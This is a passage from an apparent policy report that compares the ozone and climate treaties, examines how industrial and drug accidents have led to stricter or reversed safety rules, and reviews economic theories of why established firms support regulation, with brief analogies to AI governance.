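Developing countries had to finish by 2010. Both phase-outs allowed some exemptions, such as for asthma inhalers.

A smaller change shows how the procedure works. HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products, also damage the ozone layer, but less. Richer countries had agreed to cap their HCFC consumption at its 1989 level plus 3.1% of their 1989 CFC consumption, with both weighted by the harm they do to ozone. In 1995 the parties lowered the 3.1% to 2.8%, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. For a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs in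 1989, the cap fell from 4,100 tonnes to 3,800. The parties adopted the change on 7 December, and it became binding on all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

The procedure can also loosen a limit. At Quito in 2018, the parties used it to slightly expand the uses for which richer countries could still consume small amounts of HCFCs.

Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties first controlled HCFCs through the Copenhagen Amendment. In 2016, after governments had discussed the idea since 2009, they agreed the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, another group of substitutes, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. The United States did not ratify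 the amendment until 2022. An AI treaty that listed dangerous capabilities would have the same weakness if tightening the rules for a listed capability were easy but adding a new one required ratification.

The United Nations (2018) says in its handbook on the parent treaty that the ozone layer is healing, and expects it to recover by around mid-century.

### The Paris cycle of pledges

Each party to the Paris Agreement decides for itself how far to limit its emissions. Every five years it submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, which is supposed to go further than the last. Halfway between rounds, the parties compare their collective progress with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The first of these reviews, called global stocktakes, ended in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels.

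None of these steps allows other countries to raise a party's pledge. The stocktake does not assign cuts to individual countries, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. A country must submit a pledge but has no legal duty to achieve it. When governments adopted the agreement, they noted with concern that emissions under the first pledges would reach 55 billion tonnes in 2030, compared with the 40 billion they thought compatible with 2°C.

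A country can also meet the expectation of progress with a stronger pledge that requires no new action. If its emissions are already likely to fall by 20% because old coal plants are closing, for example, it can raise its pledge from 10% to 15%. Real pledges can have similar slack. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that Turkey and Russia were likely to cut emissions faster than they had promised. India will probably meet its target for emissions relative to the size of its economy while its total emissions rise, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

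### What happened to projected warming

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report projects how much warming current policies and pledges would lead to this century. Each projection is a level that warming has about a two-thirds chance of staying below.

| Date of projection | Current policies continue | Countries fulfil their pledges | They also meet net-zero targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the Paris Agreement, 2015 | Just below 4°C | 3–3.5°C | – |
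| 2024 report | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 1.9°C |
| 2025 report | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 2026 report | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

Projected warming under current policies has fallen by more than 1°C since 2015. UNEP calls the Paris Agreement pivotal in this improvement, but its figures don't separate the treaty's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Solar capacity grew seven times as fast as UNEP's 2015 scenarios had assumed, and governments and companies had reasons besides the treaty to build it. UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also attributes 0.1°C of the improvement it reports to better methods.

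Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, attributed the 2026 increase mainly to the US withdrawal from the agreement and upward revisions of past emissions, as quoted in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, and the treaty imposes no penalty for leaving. UNEP then replaced the US pledge with a projection based on current US policies. This also made the gap between the world's pledges and policies look smaller, even though few governments had done more to meet their pledges.

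UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world could no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming by more than 0.1°C. The lowest path still available peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about a 50% chance of success. It requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, according to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The previous benchmark, which allowed almost no overshoot, would have required cuts of 5.0% a year from 2019. Delay has therefore made the necessary cuts steeper, even though the new path allows more warming. Each five-year pledge cycle with emissions at the present level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

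### The 2025 round of pledges

Countries had to submit pledges for 2035 by February 2025, but 95% missed the deadline. By the end of August 2026, the UN's climate secretariat had received 127 new pledges covering 154 parties, because the European Union files one for itself and its 27 members. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports the secretariat's estimate that the pledges would bring global emissions 6% below the 2019 level by 2035. The cut would be 9% if countries also carried out the parts they had made conditional, usually on foreign money or technology.

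According to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), emissions need to fall by 37% over the same period to limit warming to 2°C, and by 60% to limit it to 1.5°C. A year earlier, the secretariat estimated a 10% cut, but that figure included the US pledge and assumptions about countries that had not yet filed, so the lower estimate of 6% does not mean that other governments weakened their pledges.

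Estimates of the new pledges' effect vary with the countries and baseline used. *The new NDCs for 2035*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, covers 104 parties that had filed pledges by March 2026. PBL estimates that these pledges would cut emissions to 8–9% below 2019 levels by 2035, or 11–12% below with their conditional parts included. It also found that the gap between pledged and necessary cuts is wider in 2035 than in 2030, because the necessary cuts grow faster. Only five of the 14 new pledges it examined from G20 economies matched the economy's share of the cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5°C under any of PBL's methods for dividing them.

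Few governments used the round to strengthen their targets for 2030, although the agreement lets them do so at any time. Mexico was the only G20 country that did.

### The conference in Antalya

The November 2026 climate conference, COP31, did not produce an overall agreement. Turkey and Australia, which led the talks, proposed a text called the Antalya Pact that did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

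Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, says that the EU threatened to walk out and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises on finance. The European Parliament's research note *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead describes a small group that blocked any mention of fossil fuels and a larger group that refused to accept a text without one.

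Either group could block the pact because the parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule and decide by consensus. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that the parties did adopt 46 other decisions. But they could not agree on guidance for the content of future pledges or on how to make decisions, and postponed both questions to the next conference. The pact would not have changed any country's pledge, so its collapse is better evidence of how hard it is to reform the Paris process than of lost emission cuts.

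### Testing the explanations

The treaties differ in at least five ways that could explain their results.

| Possible explanation | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Binding adjustment | Parties can tighten everyone's schedule | Each country sets its own pledge |
| Trade measures | Parties restrict trade with non-parties | None |
| Funding | A fund pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance | Much larger finance, but not a fund that covers the cost of required cuts |
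| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Thousands of firms in many industries |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within a few years | Cheap for electricity, less so for steel, cement and aviation |

The two treaties differ in all five ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. Comparisons within each treaty are more useful because they can hold some of the conditions constant.

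Once governments agreed to tighten controls, binding adjustment put the change into force faster than amendment did. The HCFC change of 1995 bound every party within eight months, whereas the Kigali Amendment took more than two years to enter into force and then bound only the countries that had ratified it. Amendment took even longer under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. Governments adopted new targets for 2013 to 2020 in December 2012, but the amendment did not have enough ratifications to take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

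It is less clear that an adjustment clause would have made governments willing to tighten their Paris pledges. Governments accept such a clause more readily when they expect later cuts to be affordable. If the Paris negotiators had insisted on one, the United States and other large emitters might never have joined. Montreal's clause may therefore be partly a result of ozone depletion being an easier problem, rather than an independent cause of the protocol's success.

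Trade measures probably did more to bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, and keep them there, than to set the level of the cuts. Parties stopped buying CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also restricted imports from non-parties of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a country that exported these goods would have lost customers by staying out. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, followed the rules to avoid the restrictions. Because nearly every country joined, the parties rarely had to apply the restrictions, and their separate effect is hard to measure. The United States faced no comparable loss of trade when it left the Paris Agreement. The EU has begun to charge for the carbon emitted in making some imports, but the charge does not depend on whether the exporting country belongs to the agreement.

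There is better evidence for **funding** because of its timing. China and India did not join in 1987, objecting that they would have to pay for a problem richer countries had caused. At a 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with a budget of up to $240 million for its first three years. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund is not the only possible reason, since the London meeting also made other changes and the trade restrictions were approaching, but both governments had made such help a condition of joining.

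More money would not close the Paris gap by itself. Developing countries' current pledges include further cuts if they receive support, but these would raise the global cut in 2035 only from 6% to 9%. Countries might promise more if they trusted that the money would come. Global climate finance already averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, but much of it was private investment in such things as solar farms and electric cars. The Multilateral Fund was far smaller, but it tied its payments to specific cuts that the recipients had accepted.

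The case of methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to sterilise soil, helps to partly separate the effect of substitutes from the effect of the treaty's procedures. It came under the same adjustment rule, trade measures and fund as CFCs, and few companies made it. Richer countries agreed to phase it out by 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers argued that they had no adequate replacement. The parties let the United States use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005, and exemptions continued for years. A strong procedure did not produce a quick phase-out where users lacked good alternatives, although the growers' political influence may also have helped them get exemptions.

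Since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have become much cheaper and expanded faster than expected, and projected warming has fallen, but new pledges have remained weak. Better substitutes can therefore reduce harm without leading governments to accept much stricter commitments. The development of substitutes also depends partly on regulation. Several CFC replacements were not ready in 1987, and chemical companies invested heavily in them once they expected demand for CFCs to disappear.

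**The small number of producers** is the hardest explanation to test. It made CFCs easier to monitor, and one company's decision could matter a great deal, as when DuPont, the largest producer, changed its position in 1988. But all the main chemicals under the Montreal Protocol came from relatively few companies, while fossil fuels have many producers and even more users. Neither treaty offers a comparison in which only the number of producers changes, so it is unclear from these treaties whether the CFC phase-out would have been possible with thousands of producers. The case of methyl bromide does suggest that having few producers is not enough when many users depend on the product.

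## Accidents as triggers for stricter rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits after scheduled assessments, but historians of safety law more often attribute stricter rules to disasters, such as a deadly explosion or a poisonous medicine. An explosion at one chemical plant does not make similar plants more hazardous, but it suddenly increases support for regulating them more strictly.

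People who say that safety rules are written in blood may mean that accidents cause tightening, that tightening rarely happens without them, or that the resulting rules last. Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose an industry has 100 serious accidents in thirty years and the government tightens its rules 12 times, ten of them soon after an accident. A historian who starts with the reforms will find that 83% followed an accident, but starting with the accidents would show that only 10% were soon followed by a reform. Neither percentage measures how long the reforms lasted.

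Tightening clearly can happen without an accident, as EPA's particle limits and most of the early backfitting at older American nuclear plants show.

### From accident to rule

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* studied the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups then try to expand or contain the issue. The effects depend on the event and on who is already active in the field.

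An accident usually needs four things to change a rule. The first is attention, which an accident attracts because officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. The second is blame. If an inquiry blames a gap in the law, legislators have a reason to close it, but if it blames a reckless manager, they may be content with a prosecution. The third is a ready proposal, because attention fades faster than officials can draft a complicated rule. The fourth is an organised advocate who keeps pressing for the proposal after the news coverage ends. American engineers and geologists did this for earthquake safety, and Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977.

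The proposal that succeeds after an accident may have little to do with what went wrong. Birkland (2018) warns against assuming that an event makes a problem clearer and so speeds up policies aimed at its real cause. An event also gives advocates better arguments for changes they already wanted. Supporters of stricter AI rules who expect an accident to help them would therefore need to draft those rules before it happens.

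Governments can also respond without changing much. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses it describes range from inaction behind a cosmetic change to new incentives, greater transparency, reorganised agencies and tighter standards. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) note that scholars often observe that crises spur regulation.

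### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, in a sweet but poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the syrup's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and the law did not require a toxicity test. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), 105 patients died. The FDA could seize the syrup only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

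Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June, but the reform effort began before the deaths. Supporters had introduced the first version of the bill in 1933, and the Senate had passed versions in 1935 and March 1937. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the 1906 drug law was widely recognised as obsolete by the 1930s, and that most of the arguments about its replacement had been settled by 1937, but Congress had stalled.

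Most of the law predated the accident. The earlier bills already extended regulation to cosmetics and medical devices and strengthened the government's powers over food and drugs, but they did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The deaths hastened the bill's passage and led Congress to add that requirement, the law's most important provision on new drugs. A company now had to send FDA its safety evidence and could start selling after 60 days if the agency did not object.

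Carpenter and Sin examine this law in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). They point out that scholars now routinely say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals, and that these terms cover events as different as Upton Sinclair's novel about meatpacking, the sudden gas leak at Bhopal in India, and slow-developing epidemics. With a definition that broad, a historian could find a crisis before almost any law.

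The 1962 law corresponds much less closely to the accident that triggered it. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA had never approved it, because Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing it, had used the 1938 law to keep asking for better safety evidence. The company had nonetheless distributed samples to more than 1,000 American doctors.

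Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959. His bill would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and would have limited their patent rights, but a Senate committee had weakened it by June 1962. In July, American newspapers reported Kelsey's role in keeping thalidomide off the market, and in October Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill, though without the patent limits. It required companies to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies and to get FDA approval before selling a drug. It also required patients' consent to experimental drugs, with some exceptions.

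Thalidomide was unsafe, but it worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Even so, the scandal won enough votes in Congress to pass Kefauver's existing proposal for that requirement. The requirement also applied to many older drugs. FDA spent more than twenty years reviewing over 3,400 drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Congress has since allowed FDA to accept one good trial with supporting evidence in some cases, but companies still have to prove that a new drug works.

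### Seveso and the three directives

On 10 July 1976, a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin, and the authorities evacuated more than 600 people. Six years later, the European Community adopted a directive on major industrial accidents. It required plants with large quantities of dangerous substances to identify their hazards, prepare for emergencies and send the authorities a safety report similar to a safety case.

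| Version | What it added | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso I, 1982 | Hazard identification, safety reports and emergency plans | The Seveso release |
| Amendments, 1987 and 1988 | More substances and storage sites | Bhopal in 1984 and a warehouse fire near Basel in 1986 |
| Seveso II, 1996 | Safety management systems, regular inspections and controls on building near plants | Experience with the first directive and its amendments |
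| Amendment, 2003 | More explosives, mining activities and ammonium nitrate | A cyanide spill in Romania and explosions in Enschede and Toulouse |
| Seveso III, 2012 | A new chemical classification and more public information | A change in EU chemicals law |

The directives were tightened both after new accidents and without one. Later accidents mostly widened coverage, while the 1996 directive made larger changes to how firms had to manage risk. EU governments produced the third version because they had to align the directive with a new classification system, not because of a disaster, and they used the occasion to strengthen other provisions.

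The EU's procedure probably also protected these gains. A newly elected national government can't repeal a directive on its own, because the European Commission must propose the repeal and the European Parliament and enough other governments must agree to it. The same procedure helps explain why the first directive took six years.

### Offshore wells after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and spilling millions of barrels of oil. Its blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades meant to seal an out-of-control well, had failed. The House of Representatives passed a broad offshore safety bill that summer, but the Senate did not, so most of the drilling safety reforms came from the Interior Department.

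The department split the agency that had both sold drilling rights and enforced safety rules. Its new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) adopted some urgent measures quickly but did not finish its main well control rule until April 2016. That rule set stricter requirements for blowout preventers, well design, cementing and real-time monitoring of wells.

BSEE revised the rule under the first Trump administration. The bureau's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) lists changes to well design, casing, cementing, monitoring and the equipment for containing an underwater leak. Safety and Health Magazine's *Offshore drilling safety rule gets update* reports that the revision rolled back about 20% of the original 342 provisions, though this count does not measure how much protection each one gave. The rule may also have provided less protection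 before the revision than its text suggested, since Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* cites reports that the bureau had granted 1,700 waivers.

In 2023, the Interior Department said that the 2019 version of the well control rule had weakened certain safety provisions, and it reversed some of those changes. According to Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*, the new version required operators to start analysing an equipment failure within 90 days and to report failure data to BSEE as well as to a designated third party. If BSEE could not witness a test of a blowout preventer, operators had to give it the results within 72 hours.

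BSEE proposed another reversal in February 2026. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would give operators 120 days to start a failure analysis. Operators would no longer have to send BSEE the qualifications of the independent experts who check their equipment, unless the agency asked for them. BSEE expects no harm to safety, and the estimated savings for the whole industry are only $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year.

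This dispute is mostly about how operators prove that they comply. The 2016 rule called for inspectors approved in advance by BSEE, but BSEE never published a list of them, and the 2019 version dropped the requirement. The 2023 version let operators choose independent experts but made them submit the experts' credentials. Under the 2026 proposal, operators would keep those credentials on file instead. Blowout preventers must still meet much stricter requirements than in 2010, but BSEE would see less of the evidence by default.

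The division of the old agency proved easier to undo. The Interior Secretary had ordered it in 2010, and a successor reversed it with another order in July 2026. The new Marine Minerals Administration again combines leasing with safety enforcement, despite warnings from people who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The department has also proposed loosening its separate 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*).

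### Chemical plants after West, Texas

A fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion on 17 April 2013 that killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. That August, President Obama ordered agencies to improve chemical safety. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* describes what followed. EPA published amendments to its chemical accident rules in January 2017, a week before President Trump took office, but gave companies until 2021 or 2022 to meet the main new requirements. In December 2019, EPA repealed most of these before they applied. It restored and expanded them in 2024, then proposed in February 2026 to remove or weaken many of them again.

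| Requirement | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of safer technology | Added for chemical, paper and petroleum plants | Removed | Restored for chemical and petroleum plants | Only for new high-hazard processes |
| Independent audits | Added in some circumstances | Removed | Restored | Removed, or limited to plants with two accidents in five years |
| Hazard information for the public | Added | Mostly removed | Restored on request | Replaced by a limited EPA database |
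| Coordination with local emergency services | Added | Kept with changes | Kept with additions | Some changes to notification and exercises |

The 2024 version went further than the earlier one in some respects. It required some plants to adopt at least one practicable safety measure as well as study the options, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). But the deadline for most of its requirements is May 2027, fourteen years after the explosion, according to Mondaq. EPA expected to complete the 2026 revision before then, in late 2026, so companies may never have to meet some of those requirements.

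Coordination with emergency services was the main exception. Plants had to start it in March 2018, and it survived the 2019 repeal. It was one of the cheaper requirements, so its survival doesn't prove that early compliance protected it.

EPA argues that its older rules were working. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports EPA's finding that accidents at regulated plants fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The main new requirements were not in force during those years, so they cannot have caused the 45% decline directly. This supports EPA's position, but yearly totals are a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster. OMB, the White House budget office, lists EPA's estimate that the proposal would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year. These savings give industry a much stronger reason to seek repeal than the well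 control proposal does.

None of the versions would have regulated ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded, and EPA has never added it. The depot also held ammonia, which EPA's rules did cover. The EU, by contrast, widened its coverage of ammonium nitrate in 2003, two years after an explosion of the substance in Toulouse killed about 30 people. The cause of the Texas fire was also disputed. Federal investigators announced in 2016 that someone had set it deliberately, and industry groups cited this when they asked EPA to reconsider the rule.

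### Accidents that changed little

Fine dust from sugar, wood or metal can explode when it hangs in the air. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, counted 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005 that killed 119 workers. In 2006 it urged OSHA to write a general standard. Two years later, a dust explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery killed 14 people. The House passed a bill that would have forced OSHA to act, but the Senate did not. OSHA began work on a standard in 2009 and dropped it from its agenda in 2017.

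Despite public attention, a ready proposal and organised advocates, including trade unions, this accident did not lead to the standard, though OSHA did increase inspections. OSHA had issued a standard for grain handling in 1987, ten years after grain explosions killed 59 people in a single month. The same agency can therefore respond differently to similar hazards, and even a successful response may come many years after public attention has faded.

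Shocks appear less likely to lead to reform in studies that count events first and then look for reforms than in histories of famous laws. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021), Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more frequent or more severe natural disasters did not generally improve their disaster policies more. Natural hazards have no manufacturer to blame, so the result may not apply fully to industrial accidents.

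A shock can also lead to looser rules. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied American state legislatures in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). Legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Republican-controlled legislatures enacted more laws loosening restrictions, while the study found no significant effect on laws enacted under Democratic control. Gun policy is unusually partisan, but the study shows that attention alone does not determine which way a rule changes.

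### Rules fitted to the last accident

Critics object that reforms made after an accident guard against its exact repetition and neglect other dangers. For example, the passenger steamer *Eastland* rolled over beside its dock in Chicago in 1915, killing 844 people. Weeks earlier, its owners had added lifeboats and rafts in response to a law that Congress passed after the *Titanic* sank with too few lifeboats. The *Eastland* already had a history of instability, so the extra weight was probably only part of the cause.

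The objection is strongest against rules that prescribe specific equipment. A government can instead require firms to look for hazards that have not yet caused an accident, as the Seveso directives do. Britain chose this approach after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Its 1992 regulations required a safety case for every offshore installation. The effectiveness of such duties depends heavily on how well officials can judge firms' assessments, whereas inspectors can check compliance with an equipment rule by, for example, counting lifeboats.

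The 1962 drug law and the 2017 chemical rules did not closely fit the accidents that prompted them, because each included proposals that advocates had developed for other reasons. This can help when the proposals address a wider danger, but it can also leave the original gap open, as happened with ammonium nitrate.

### Which changes lasted

The reforms differed in how long they took, who adopted them and whether firms had to comply before a new government reconsidered them.

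| Reform | Time from shock to adoption | Adopted by | Main duties applied before reconsideration? | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | Under 1 year | Congress | Yes | Tightened in 1962 |
| 1962 drug law | Under 1 year | Congress | Yes | Main requirement still in force |
| Seveso I | 6 years | European Community | Yes | Tightened several times |
| Well control rule | 6 years | US agency | Partly | About a fifth rolled back in 2019 |
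| Chemical accident amendments | Under 4 years | US agency | Mostly no | Mostly repealed in 2019 |

Adoption by a legislature fits the pattern better than speed, which cannot explain it alone because Seveso I took as long as the well control rule. In 1990, six years after Bhopal, Congress ordered EPA to regulate chemical accidents. The basic programme that EPA created in 1996 is still in force, while the amendments EPA later added to it at its own discretion have changed with each administration. Congress can still weaken a statute, as it did in 2018 when it loosened parts of the banking law it had passed after the financial crisis.

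Early compliance probably helped as well. Once a firm has built a laboratory or trained its staff, repeal saves it less money, so path dependence can protect a stricter rule as well as a weak baseline. By contrast, the companies that lobbied against the 2017 chemical amendments had not yet had to pay for most of the required changes.

In these five cases, the reforms that legislatures adopted were also the ones that firms had to follow before anyone reconsidered them, so the effects of the two conditions cannot be separated. All five cases are well known, and none involves an accident that led to no reform. They support only the limited conclusion that a reform is more likely to last when a legislature adopts it with broad support and its main duties apply before the next change of government.

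## Why established firms sometimes support stricter rules

Chemical companies lobbied against EPA's accident rules, which they would have to pay to comply with. Other firms have supported stricter rules for their own products. DuPont eventually did so for ozone-destroying chemicals, and Philip Morris did so for cigarettes. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have backed bills that would affect them. Economists explain some of this support by noting that a rule can cost a firm's competitors more than it costs the firm.

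### From Stigler to raising rivals' costs

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He used US quotas on imported oil to explain why industries seek rules instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in subsidies, except that they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner that entered the business. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

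Industries also seek rules that hold back competing products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Stigler compared the weight limits for four-wheel trucks in 48 states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of the trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not match, and where more roads had good surfaces. The result for road surfaces also fits the ordinary explanation that officials wanted to protect weak roads.

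An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler's most famous line claims too much. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, takes a milder view. He accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, because large firms can bear the cost of drug approval or bank regulation more easily than small ones (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022).

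Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyzed when a dominant firm profits from raising its competitors' costs. In a price war, the dominant firm loses money until its rivals give up. Raising their costs instead makes them sell less immediately, so the dominant firm can gain even if they stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

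Suppose a rule makes every firm spend $10 million a year on testing. This adds $1 per unit for a firm that sells 10 million units and $10 for one that sells 1 million. If the price rises by $3, the large firm gains $2 per unit, or $20 million a year if its sales don't fall, while the small firm loses $7 per unit. If the price rises by less than $1, the large firm loses too. The price rises if some small firms close or never start. It does not rise automatically, because a fixed cost does not make an extra unit more expensive to produce.

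Other rules raise the cost of each unit. Before the large firm adjusts its own output, the price then rises by

Δ*p* = Δ*c* / (1 + *d*/((1 − *s*) × *f*)).

Here Δ*c* is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and *s* is the large firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers purchase *d*% less and small firms produce *f*% more. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. If Δ*c* is $4, *s* is 60%, *d* is 0.5 and *f* is 1.25, the price rises by $2. If buyers can more easily go without the product, so that *d* is 1.5, the price rises by only $1. A firm with 90% of the market gains less than one with 60% because it has few rivals left to burden; with *d* back at 0.5, the price would rise by only 80 cents.

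The model includes what consumers lose through higher prices but not what workers or neighbours gain from a safer industry, so a rule that raises rivals' costs can still be worth having.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that openly asked for protection from competitors would win few votes. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how firms that want this protection gain from allies with better motives. While reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s, Yandle noticed that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing a costly rule. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and welcome laws that close legal bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the same laws on moral grounds.

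Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers and Baptists care about different parts of a law. Bootleggers want to stop legal sales but would oppose a law against drinking on Sundays. He regarded grandfather clauses, stricter limits for new plants and rules that prescribe a technology as signs of a coalition between the two groups. His leading example was the 1977 requirement for scrubbers on new coal plants.

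Yandle also described the case of the northern spotted owl, a threatened bird of the Pacific Northwest. In the early 1990s, restrictions to protect it closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres, but lumber prices soared, and its profits for the first quarter of 1992 were 81% higher than a year earlier. Weyerhaeuser's gain does not show that it brought about the restrictions, several of which came from court decisions.

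### Evidence from share prices and profits

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, tested the theory on OSHA's 1978 standard for cotton dust, which causes a lung disease in textile workers. If investors expected the standard to help some firms by hurting others, shares in the firms it helped should have risen when it became more likely to take effect. The study examined the monthly returns of 14 textile firms during 1980, the year the standard took effect. Both cotton and synthetic-fibre firms had higher returns than would be expected from the performance of the overall stock market.

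Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, disputed this result. They used daily returns around 17 events in the standard's history. No single event had a significant effect on share prices, but their best estimate for all the events together was a 23% fall in the value of cotton firms. Larger cotton firms did no better than smaller ones. Their method is more convincing than using a year of monthly returns, which also reflect whatever else happened to the textile industry that year. But their estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the standard had almost no effect.

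Because share prices reflect only what investors expect, Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, compared textile and clothing firms' accounts from 1974 to 1991. They found that surviving firms became more efficient after the Supreme Court upheld the cotton dust standard in 1981, and that large firms were more efficient than small ones. Many firms had bought modern machinery that reduced dust and raised output. However, the number of firms fell throughout the period while imports grew, so the least efficient firms may have left the industry for reasons unrelated to dust.

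In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1987) used data on wages and profits across manufacturing industries to separate the direct cost of OSHA and EPA rules from an indirect effect, the advantage a firm gains when the same rules cost its competitors more. They concluded that the indirect effect outweighed the direct cost for some firms, mainly large ones and those in the older industrial states of the North. Other differences between firms can distort comparisons like this, and evidence of who gained from the rules is only indirect evidence of who lobbied for them.

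The textile industry lobbied against OSHA's cotton dust standard. According to Public Citizen's *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives*, its trade association sued OSHA to block it. The equipment then cost $245 million, less than half of the $550 million that OSHA's consultants had forecast. In *Cotton dust regulation*, Viscusi (1984) judged that the standard was protecting workers as expected, but that cheaper methods could achieve much the same result. By then, large textile firms seemed to have an interest in keeping the standard in its original form, because they had already paid to comply, while a smaller or newer competitor might have benefited from a cheaper alternative.

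### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont opposed controls on CFCs for about a decade after chemists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy ozone. In 1986 it endorsed international limits. In early March 1988 it still rejected drastic cuts, telling senators that the science did not call for them (quoted in the campaign case study *Du Pont*). About three weeks later, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

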